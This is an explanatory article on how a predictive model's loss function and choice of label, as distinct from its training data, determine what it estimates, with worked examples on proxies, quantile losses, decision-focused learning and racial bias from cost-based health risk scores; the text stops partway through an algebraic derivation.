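# What a predictive model is optimised to do, as distinct from the data it is trained on

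## What is a model's objective, and how does it differ from its training data?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from what is known. A spam filter estimates the probability that an email is junk from its text, and a credit score estimates a borrower's risk of default from their history. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by trying out settings of a large formula on recorded examples and keeping the settings that score well. The finished model therefore depends on both the examples and how the settings are scored. The scoring can spoil a model even when the examples are accurate, plentiful and representative, and it is easier to overlook than bad examples when a model goes wrong.

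### The parts of a training problem

Each example is a row in a table. The columns that the model may use are its inputs, X. One further column holds the answer that the model should learn to produce, and the entry in that column is the row's label, Y. All the rows together are the training data. The model is a function, f, and f(X) is its prediction for a row. A loss function turns the difference between prediction and label into a penalty. Under squared loss, for instance, an error of 4 costs 16, as much as sixteen separate errors of 1. Training then comes down to a single instruction:

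choose f to minimise the average, over all rows, of loss(f(X), Y)

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, here the average loss. The computer usually starts with an arbitrary f, measures the average loss, shifts the numbers inside f slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeats this many times.

A person chooses more of this than the formula suggests. The designer decides which column counts as Y and which columns count as X, what penalty goes with which error, how wide a family of functions the search may cover, and which rows enter the average. The entries in the columns come from elsewhere: from clerks, sensors, customers, doctors. (Whether a label then belongs to the data or to the objective is open to dispute, since the designer picks the column and the world fills it in.)

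The formula has no term for the designer's purpose. The intended target is the quantity or result that someone builds the model to predict or bring about. The trained target is the recorded quantity that the model learns to reproduce, and any difference between the two is a target mismatch. A low average loss is good evidence that f reproduces the trained target, but it is evidence about the intended target only to the extent that the two correspond.

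Sometimes the training data record exactly what a model is meant to predict. Carpentries Incubator's *Preparing to train a model*, a lesson for beginners, gives the example of forecasting tomorrow's temperature. Past temperatures are on record, and a forecast does not change the weather. Google's *Datasets*, teaching material for engineers, gives a harder example, in which a company wants to post helmet coupons to people who own bicycles. Its records don't show who owns a bicycle, but they do show who recently bought one. A recent purchase can therefore serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. It is quite a good proxy, though some people buy bicycles as gifts. *Datasets* contrasts it with a "direct" label, which matches the prediction exactly. But even a direct label matches only the prediction somebody has written down. Here that is bicycle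 ownership, whereas the company presumably wants to sell helmets, and many bicycle owners already have one. A proxy can have much more serious consequences in other settings, as when a hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care to stand in for their need of it.

### One table, three models

A firm might want software to sort job applications. Its records cover everyone who applied in past years, and any of three columns could serve as the label: whether the firm hired the person, whether the person stayed two years, and how their manager rated them out of 5. Four invented rows show why the choice matters.

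| Past applicant | Years of experience | Test score | Was hired | Stayed two years | Manager's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 61 | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | 1 | 88 | yes | no | 5 |
| C | 3 | 74 | yes | yes | 2 |
| D | 2 | 90 | no | (blank) | (blank) |

A very crude learning rule is enough, such as giving each new applicant the label of the most similar labelled past applicant. On these four rows the rule makes no errors, so its average loss is zero whichever column the firm picks.

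Now someone applies with two years of experience and a test score of 91. If "was hired" is the label, the closest row is D and the model's output is no. D never joined, so D has no tenure or rating to copy, and the other two models fall back on B. The tenure model predicts that the newcomer will leave within two years. The ratings model predicts a 5, the highest mark in the table. The records are the same each time and contain no mistakes, and the firm has three answers about one person: reject, will leave, best of the lot. (The blanks in D's row are a difficulty of their own, because the firm's earlier decisions settled who could have a label at all.)

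Each model reproduces what its column records. The first reproduces recruiters' decisions, including their bad ones. Training it on a million rows instead of four would make it copy the recruiters more closely, but it would be no better than they were at spotting talent. The second reproduces tenure, though a good worker may leave for a better offer and a poor one may stay because they have no other offer. The third reproduces managers' opinions. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) is a report on how the US Army Air Forces chose and trained aircrew in the Second World War. In it, Thorndike would not accept even superiors' ratings in a theatre of combat as the final measure of a pilot, because what mattered was how well the pilot performed, and a rating was only a superior's opinion of that.

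None of the three columns is "will do the job well", and adding one would be difficult because someone would first have to decide what doing the job well consists of. Employers' psychologists faced this problem a century ago. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) listed quantity and quality of output, rate of advancement and length of service as aspects of success. An investigator could quantify any of these and use it as a criterion for checking whether a selection test works. They saw that the choice of criterion partly determined which people to study, which abilities to look for and which tests to try, and that a test might predict one sort of accomplishment and not another. They preferred to check a test against each criterion separately, but they also allowed the investigator to combine several, weighting each by how important he judged it to be. In the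 firm's case, a blend of tenure and ratings would be a fourth label, and the firm would also have to choose the weights.

### Three ways of stating an objective

The applicant models use supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. The objective is the average loss against those labels, so the models are trained to predict whatever the label column records.

Language models start with pretraining, where the text itself supplies the labels. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training minimises the average loss over a very large body of text, so the target is whichever token comes next in that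 text.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and a rule that the designer has written or trained gives the result a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the system to maximise the total reward it can expect. This does not require a correct answer for each example. The data come largely from the system's own attempts, and the reward rule defines the objective.

### An older worry

The problem of aiming at a recorded substitute for the real goal is much older than machine learning. Personnel psychologists call their version the criterion problem, and Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, a review that starts in 1917, observed that most if not all of the field's pioneers had addressed it. Thorndike's wartime report, the basis for his textbook of two years later (Thorndike (1949), in *Personnel selection*), distinguished the ultimate criterion, which is the final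 goal of selection or training, from the substitutes available to researchers. A bombardier's goal was to put every bomb on the target in combat, but the psychologists mostly had records of whether cadets passed their courses. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same concern about machines that learn. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that adjusted their strategy to fit the record of games won and lost, and that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. In checkers, winning by the rules is the whole goal. A machine for fighting a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably kill everyone. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Where people cannot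 intervene once such a machine is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same problem among people in a paper on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B; universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward published research.

Kerr's word "folly" is arguably too strong as a general verdict. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, in which case a reward that looks inconsistent with the stated hope can be sensible. This applies to models in a limited way. A designer may choose a mismatched target knowingly rather than by oversight, because a better one would take ten years to record or because the firm has other ways to pursue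 what the model leaves out.

### Where the fault can lie

A model can disappoint because of its data, its objective, or a gap between its objective and its purpose. Suppose the firm adopts the ratings model and a year later is unhappy with the people it has hired. Perhaps a clerk entered ratings against the wrong names, or every rating came from one unusual branch. Better records would then help. Or perhaps the loss function is badly chosen. If it averages over all applicants, telling a 2 from a 3 counts as much as telling a 4 from a 5, even though the firm only hires from the top. A different loss function would then help, with the same data. Or perhaps the model predicts ratings very well, but managers give high ratings to people who agree with them. Better data and a better loss function would then only improve the prediction of who will agree with the manager.

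Designers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels on rows kept out of training. This catches many failures, but it cannot distinguish the agreeable-employee case from success, because those labels come from the same column as the training labels.

Thorndike distinguished unreliable criteria from partly irrelevant ones. An unreliable criterion varies by chance, which weakens its relation to everything else, but a larger sample can make up for this. A partly irrelevant criterion is systematically influenced by something unrelated to the goal. In his example, a vocabulary test might predict gunnery school grades well but be useless for picking good combat gunners, even though selecting by it would appear to work.

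An invented example shows why a bigger sample does not help with this. Suppose each trainee's grade is the sum of three independent parts with equal spread: skill at gunnery, skill with words, and luck. Suppose also that the trainees take a perfect test of gunnery and a perfect test of vocabulary. Each test has a correlation with the grades of 1/√3, or about 0.58, where 1 is a perfect linear relation, so the grades give no reason to prefer either test. A model that predicts the grades from both tests will add the two scores together, because this raises the correlation with grades to 0.82. The combined score has a correlation of only 0.71 with actual gunnery, whereas the gunnery test alone has a correlation of 1. Adding the vocabulary test therefore makes the model better at predicting grades, which it was trained to do, but worse at predicting gunnery, which was the intended target. Data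 on ten times as many trainees would give more precise estimates of these correlations but would not change them.

The obvious remedy is to check the criterion against the real goal, but the wartime psychologists had trouble doing this. They reached the combat theatres only late in the war and found records that were incomplete and hard to use, so they validated most of their tests against training results that nobody had yet compared with performance in combat. Gottfredson (1991) later explained in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that it is so hard to know which measures of job performance are the right ones because there is generally no "ultimate" criterion to check them against. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, adds that selecting people by a given predictor may improve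 results in one part of an organisation and damage them in another, which a single label column would hide.

Thorndike thought statistics could show how well one criterion agrees with another, but not what the ultimate criterion should be. People have to settle that by reasoning about what they want, and he warned that this could take "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching".

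## What quantity does a loss function make a model estimate?

Two models trained on the same inputs and labels can estimate different quantities if their loss functions differ, because the inputs rarely determine the label. Ten patients with identical hospital records will not all cost the same next year, but a model that uses only those records must give all ten the same prediction. The loss function determines which prediction scores best.

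### From penalty to estimate

Call the prediction q and the outcomes Y. Under squared loss, training looks for the q that minimises the average of (q − Y)². The slope of that average, as q changes, is

2 × (q − average of Y)

which is zero only when q equals the average. Squared loss therefore makes the model estimate the mean.

Absolute loss is the unsquared size of the error, so an error of 4 gives a loss of 4. Raising the prediction q by a small step adds that step to the loss for every outcome below q and subtracts it for every outcome above. This reduces the total loss as long as more outcomes lie above q than below. The total is lowest when the numbers on each side are equal, which happens when q is the median.

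Pinball loss is absolute loss with different weights for overprediction and underprediction. If each unit of overprediction adds a to the loss and each unit of underprediction adds b, the prediction q that minimises the expected loss is the point where the share of outcomes below q is b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 9, q is the 90th percentile. Statisticians call such a point a quantile, and the median is the quantile for a = b.

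The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm penalty that language models also use for the next token. If the event happens in a share p of similar cases and the model's output is q, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = p, so the model estimates the event's probability. Squared loss on labels of 0 and 1 has the same minimum, because it is minimised by the mean label, which is the share of ones. Absolute loss is minimised by the median label, so for an event with a 10% chance the best prediction is 0.

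An invented example shows how much the choice of loss can matter. In group A, eight patients cost 1,000 each and two cost 20,000 each. In group B, all ten cost 4,000 each. The label is always cost, and only the loss changes.

| Loss | Quantity estimated | Group A | Group B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | mean | 4,800 | 4,000 | A |
| Absolute | median | 1,000 | 4,000 | B |
| Pinball, underprediction nine times as costly | 90th percentile | 20,000 | 4,000 | A |
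| Squared, on the logarithm of cost | geometric mean | about 1,820 | 4,000 | B |

The last row is included because analysts often take logarithms of skewed amounts before fitting a model, and here that reverses the ranking. More data would not make the models agree, since each already estimates its own quantity exactly. An insurer setting money aside for each group needs the mean, because ten times the mean is the group's total bill. A patient who asks what people like them usually pay probably wants something nearer the median.

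The ranking of competing forecasters also depends on the loss function used to score them. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the values were generated and always forecast the true mean for the day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Under squared error the statistician won easily, scoring 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, the optimist won. The statistician lost under these two measures because the mean is not the forecast that minimises them in expectation. Had the statistician known in advance that absolute error would be used, forecasting the median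 would have scored 0.86.

Percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome, does worse still. In Gneiting's simulation, the best strategy under it is to forecast the smallest positive number one can write down. Yet he cites a survey of organisations in which 44% of respondents used it. He advises either announcing the loss beforehand or naming the quantity wanted and scoring forecasts with a loss that matches it. Some quantities have no matching loss, such as conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the monetary losses in the worst few per cent of cases. The variance has none on its own either, though *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes that the mean and variance together do.

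### When errors cost different amounts

Pinball loss is useful because overestimates and underestimates are seldom equally harmful. The textbook case is a newsagent who must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for researchers, works through a version of it. Suppose each copy costs the shop 1 and each lost sale costs it 4. Another copy costs 1 for certain and saves 4 only if demand exceeds the stock, so the shop should add copies until the chance of running short falls to a quarter, which happens at the 75th percentile of demand. Ordering the mean demand would usually be wrong, even if the mean were forecast perfectly.

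The fix is simple here because the decision depends on only one quantile of demand. Liu also reports counterexamples with several products, where no single set of demand figures leads to the best order. A shop in that position needs the whole distribution of demand, which it can't get by changing the loss for a single-number forecast.

### Where limited accuracy goes

So far we have assumed that a model can make a separate prediction for each group of similar cases. Many models can't, because they have too few parameters or the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. For these models, the loss also determines which cases they predict accurately.

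If a model can output only three different numbers, and there are four equally common kinds of patient, who cost 100, 300, 10,000 and 14,000, it has to give two kinds the same prediction. Under squared loss, merging the two cheap kinds produces errors of 100 each, while merging the two expensive kinds produces errors of 2,000 each, so training merges the cheap ones. Under squared loss on logarithms, the errors depend only on ratios, and a threefold gap is bigger than a gap of 40%, so training merges the expensive ones. Only the model trained on logarithms would be useful to a designer who needed to distinguish patients who cost 100 from those who cost 300.

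With a fourth number, the model's predictions are all exact under either loss, so the disagreement disappears. Weighting some rows more heavily, which is another way of changing the loss, also matters most when the model cannot fit them all. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on robot planning, argues that a model with finite capacity cannot be accurate everywhere and does not need to be, because accuracy where it matters for the task can be enough.

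### Accurate predictions and good decisions

It is often hard to tell from the prediction error which mistakes will affect a decision. Suppose two roads will take 30 and 28 minutes. If a model predicts 29 and 29.5 minutes, both estimates are close, but a driver who relies on them will choose the slower road. The driver would choose the faster road using a model that predicted 60 and 10 minutes, even though both estimates are far off.

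Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, built a loss on this observation. Their SPO loss (from the title) is the true cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision available. In the example, it is 2 minutes for the first model and 0 for the second. They illustrated the loss with 20 data points and two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single input, fitting a straight line to each road's cost. The least-squares lines followed the data closely but crossed at the wrong input value, so the model chose the costlier road over a range of inputs. The lines fitted under SPO loss matched the data very poorly but led to no wrong choices on it.

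SPO loss is hard to train on because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged. The loss therefore stays flat and then jumps, which gives gradient-based training no useful slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead trained on SPO+, a smoother substitute that is never lower than the SPO loss. They tested it on simulated journeys across a five-by-five grid, using linear models while making the true costs increasingly nonlinear. When the costs were linear or slightly nonlinear, least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better if the data were noisy. When the costs were strongly nonlinear, SPO+ was generally best, although with 5,000 training examples it was roughly matched by a random forest, a flexible method that used no information about routes.

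That last result suggests the advantage comes mainly from the straight lines being wrong. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) supports this with a proof that, for a general class of problems, ordinary estimation gives better decisions than decision-based training when the family of models includes the true relationship and there is enough data. The order reverses when the family does not include it. Liu explains that a decision loss discards information, because it gives the same score to all predictions that lead to the same decision. This helps a model that cannot be right everywhere to be right where the decision changes, but if the model could have been right everywhere, the discarded information would have improved it. Designers rarely know whether their family of models includes the true relationship, but they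 can train both ways and compare the decisions on held-out cases. A model trained purely on SPO loss is also useless for other purposes, such as telling the driver when they will arrive.

A similar gap appears in model-based reinforcement learning, where software learns a model of how its surroundings respond to each action, then uses it to compare sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Training scores the model on how well it predicts the next step, but the designer wants reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it on cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They took a model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that cut the reward without lowering the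 prediction score. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for that damage, so the experiment shows only that a model can have a good prediction score and still lead to bad control. Their survey of normally trained models is better evidence about ordinary practice. Across 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal, they found no clear relation between prediction score and reward when the test data covered the whole range of situations. When the test data came from expert runs, higher scores tended to go with higher reward. Accuracy seemed to matter along the paths that a competent controller takes, and they tried weighting the loss towards those paths. This helped when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained too close to the path performed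 badly when the system strayed from it.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, looked for the same mismatch in a newer kind of model that predicts its own internal summary of the next image, not the image itself. They trained an existing model further and tested it after each pass through the data. On a block-pushing task, the first pass cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the error by another 11%, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen versions saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a second task, error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

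A model that starts at 90% success may have little room to improve, so Cheung and He also checked the situations that were rarest in the training data. Success there started at 80% and was no higher after the fifth pass than after the first. However, they used three training runs and 50 test trajectories, which they say cannot detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The first pass did help. Prediction error looks like a reasonable way to judge a poor model but a bad way to choose among decent ones.

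Part of the reason is that total error adds up mistakes of very different importance. In an experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in the one variable that indicated the current goal made 43 of 240 runs fail, but the total error did not reflect this. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a comparable result with video generators that simulated robots for planning. Good-looking pictures did not guarantee success, and responding correctly to the robot's actions mattered more.

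Several successful systems, including MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games, use losses that penalise a model's errors according to their effect on expected reward. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed that minimising these losses, as people normally use them, does not always recover the correct model or the correct expected reward. They also proposed corrections.

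### One probability for many decisions

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the people using it can apply their own costs afterwards, so the training loss need not reflect any particular decision. Suppose a farmer can pay 1 to cover a crop that would lose 10 in the rain, and a market trader can pay 1 for an awning that would save 2. The farmer should act whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, and the trader only when it is above 50%. If the forecast is 30%, the farmer should cover the crop and the trader should not pay for the awning. Both can use the same forecast, even if the model was trained without knowing their costs.

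A rain forecast has to be calibrated for people to rely on its probabilities when making decisions, meaning that it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimises the expected loss, as with cross-entropy. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes how every decision with bounded payoffs corresponds to a proper loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) restates Foster and Vohra's result that a perfectly calibrated predictor is good for all proper losses at once, so nobody can do better by treating its 30% as some other number.

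That guarantee is limited because it compares only different uses of the same predictions. Suppose half of all cases carry a 10% risk and half a 50% risk, and a model gives every case 30%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but someone who should act when the risk is above 40% will never act, although half the cases are. Calibration alone does not ensure that a model matches the best one in some class for many losses at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes an extra condition, multiaccuracy, that is sufficient when combined with calibration. It roughly requires that the errors contain no pattern that a model in the class could have picked up. A model with too little capacity may fail this condition, and then the choice of loss matters again.

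Real models are only approximately calibrated. Designers can correct the predictions afterwards, but *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out that a correction that works for one loss function may be bad for another.

The reply is strongest for yes-or-no outcomes, where one probability describes everything that could happen, but no single number does this for a cost. In the two-group example, the prediction that would serve everyone is the whole distribution, an 80% chance of 1,000 and a 20% chance of 20,000, from which each user could work out a mean, a median or any other quantile. Liu notes that the means are enough when the loss from a decision is a sum of uncertain amounts, as with the segments of a route. The theory is less developed beyond such cases, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) notes that most existing guarantees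 cover either linear losses or one-dimensional outcomes.

Calibration also doesn't correct a label that records the wrong thing, such as the cost of a patient's care when a doctor needs to know who is ill.

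## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a stand-in for what matters?

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would gain most from them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product whose stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Because insurance claims don't record need directly, the product was trained to use a year of claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year.

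### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The researchers obtained the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

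Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not accurately measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

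Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a selection without the disparity. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably could not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict.

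The score was well calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients, but badly calibrated for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predictions with cost labels, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

Both could be true because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and on how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. In one trial they cite, Black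 patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

Overall, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. Average costs alone would have hidden the problem, because the higher figure for Black patients could be mistaken for a sign that spending follows need. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't help because the disparity was in the label.

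### The same records with three labels

In the second half of the paper, Obermeyer and colleagues test how much the choice of label matters. They trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models again excluded race and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

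| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

For each label, the model trained on it does best, but the other two come close. The cost model's high-risk group, about 3% of the sample, accounts for 10.5% of all chronic conditions, so the model is much better than chance at finding ill people. The share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the three labels look like reasonable substitutes for one another on accuracy alone.

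Even an insurer that cared only about money would have a reason to prefer the avoidable-cost label to the cost label. These programmes exist partly to save money, and they do so mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. They increase spending on primary care and help at home. Switching to the avoidable-cost label also raises the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the cost label was reasonable on its face, and it was common. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

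The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions could in principle have corrected the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

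This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because the teams changed nothing else, but weaker evidence about how well the new score measures health. The teams measured the improvement by counting chronic conditions, and health was also part of the new label, so the revised model had an advantage on that test. The count is also a proxy, because records include a condition only after somebody diagnoses it. If Black patients are more often undiagnosed, the count understates how ill they are, and the original disparity was larger than the paper reports.

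### Why more data do not help

The error of a model like this has two parts. Estimation error is the difference between the model's predictions and those it would make after training on unlimited data. It shrinks as the sample grows. Target mismatch is the difference that would remain even then, because the model would be predicting the wrong quantity perfectly. If the two parts are unrelated, their squares add up:

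total error = √(target mismatch² + estimation error²)

Here each error is a root-mean-square, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. Suppose the mismatch is 10 and the estimation error is 100/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

| Training examples | Estimation error | Target mismatch | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10.05 |
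| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.0005 |

The first hundredfold increase in data cuts the estimation error by 90% but the total error by only 29%. The second cuts the total error by about 0.5%. The developers would see large gains both times on held-out labels, because those labels contain the same mismatch. No amount of proxy data can bring the total error below 10, which is the error that 100 examples would give with a target that had no mismatch.

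A larger sample makes up for random errors in the labels, as it does for Thorndike's unreliable criteria, but not for spending that is consistently lower for some patients than for others who are equally ill. The commercial algorithm was trained on a national dataset, and the manufacturer still found the disparity when it checked millions of patients.

Better data are the right remedy when the target is sound. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passed through the skin. It estimates the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its developers calibrated it mainly on White ones. More measurements from Black patients would address that. According to the guide, the only way to find out whether the target itself is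 wrong is to state what the model ought to predict and compare its scores with that.

### Records of illness and records of care

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Their examples come from health care, where the problem is common because most medical records describe what doctors did and wrote down, which depends on more than how ill the patient was.

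*On the Hazards of Proxies II*, a blog post, describes a model that researchers built to demonstrate this problem, with no plan to use it on patients. They trained it on about 200,000 emergency department visits to predict from earlier diagnoses whether a patient would have a stroke within a week. Its strongest predictors included previous strokes and cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis, which are not plausible causes of stroke. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains that these three are signs of heavy use of health care. The label was a recorded diagnosis of stroke, and a stroke is recorded only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it and identifies it.

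Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke, whether or not they see doctors often, but doctors record 90% of the strokes among frequent visitors and 45% of those among everyone else. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 0.9%. In a model trained on these records, any input that identifies a frequent visitor, such as a sinusitis diagnosis, will double the predicted risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to examine first would favour people who already get plenty of medical attention.

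Unequal testing can have the same effect. Smith (2024), in *Accounting for bias in medical data*, reports that University of Michigan researchers found Black patients less likely than White patients to get the tests that doctors use to diagnose severe diseases such as sepsis. Training data then count some sick Black patients as healthy, and a model trained on them probably underestimates illness in Black patients. The same group has developed a correction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related difficulty with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, where patients whom nobody tests have no label at all. (Past decisions can also change the outcome itself, which the next section takes up.)

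In other cases the record is accurate but measures something other than what matters. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays using a 1950s scale based on White British men. According to the blog post, patients who are Black or who have lower incomes or less education report more pain than others with the same grade. A model that reproduced the radiologists' grades perfectly would therefore miss some of the pain. The grade may be the right label if a clinic wants to know how the joint looks, but a clinic that wants to know who is in pain should use patients' own reports as the label.

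*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The plan was for case managers to help patients with short predicted stays go home sooner, freeing up beds. The model learned that patients from poorer zip codes tended to stay longer. This may well have been true, but acting on it would have steered help away from poorer patients. The developers abandoned the model before anyone used it.

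### When an extra input makes a model worse

Developers usually give a model every input they have, expecting useful information to improve the predictions and useless information to get little weight. The sinusitis example suggests that this can go wrong when the label is a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) works out when it does, with crime as the main example.

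*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools in criminal justice. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but many crimes never reach the police, so the tools have to use a stand-in. COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again within two years or fail to appear in court, according to *Against Predictive Optimization*, a review of such systems.

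An arrest depends on the behaviour of the police as well as the defendant. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that, because police were concentrated in certain areas, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than White people who did. They also cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that, for the same amount of speeding, drivers got more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others.

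Suppose that residents of two neighbourhoods commit an average of 4 offences each a year, and that individuals vary around this average to the same degree in both. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second, so the average resident is arrested 2 times a year in the first and 0.4 times in the second. Take one person from each neighbourhood who was arrested exactly once last year. One arrest is below average in the first neighbourhood and above average in the second, so the first person probably offends less than their neighbours and the second person more.

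| | Arrests last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

(These figures assume that individual rates of offending follow a gamma distribution with shape 2, a common way to describe such variation, and that each person's offences and arrests occur at random at a steady rate.)

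A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will correctly score the first person three times as high as the second. But the second person is more likely to offend, so the ranking is backwards for the judge's purpose. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is also wrong but does less damage.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that developers should leave out an input if, among cases that are alike on all other inputs, its relation to the proxy is positive and its relation to the true outcome is negative, or vice versa. The example fits this rule because, among people with one past arrest, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood have more future arrests but fewer future offences.

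When a model is linear in the extra input, the reason takes one line of algebra. Let c be the amount by which the proxy rises, on average, when the input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed, and let b be the same amount for the true outcome. If we scale the input so that its variance is 1 once the others are known, adding it changes the model's mean squared error on the true outcome by

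c² − 2bc

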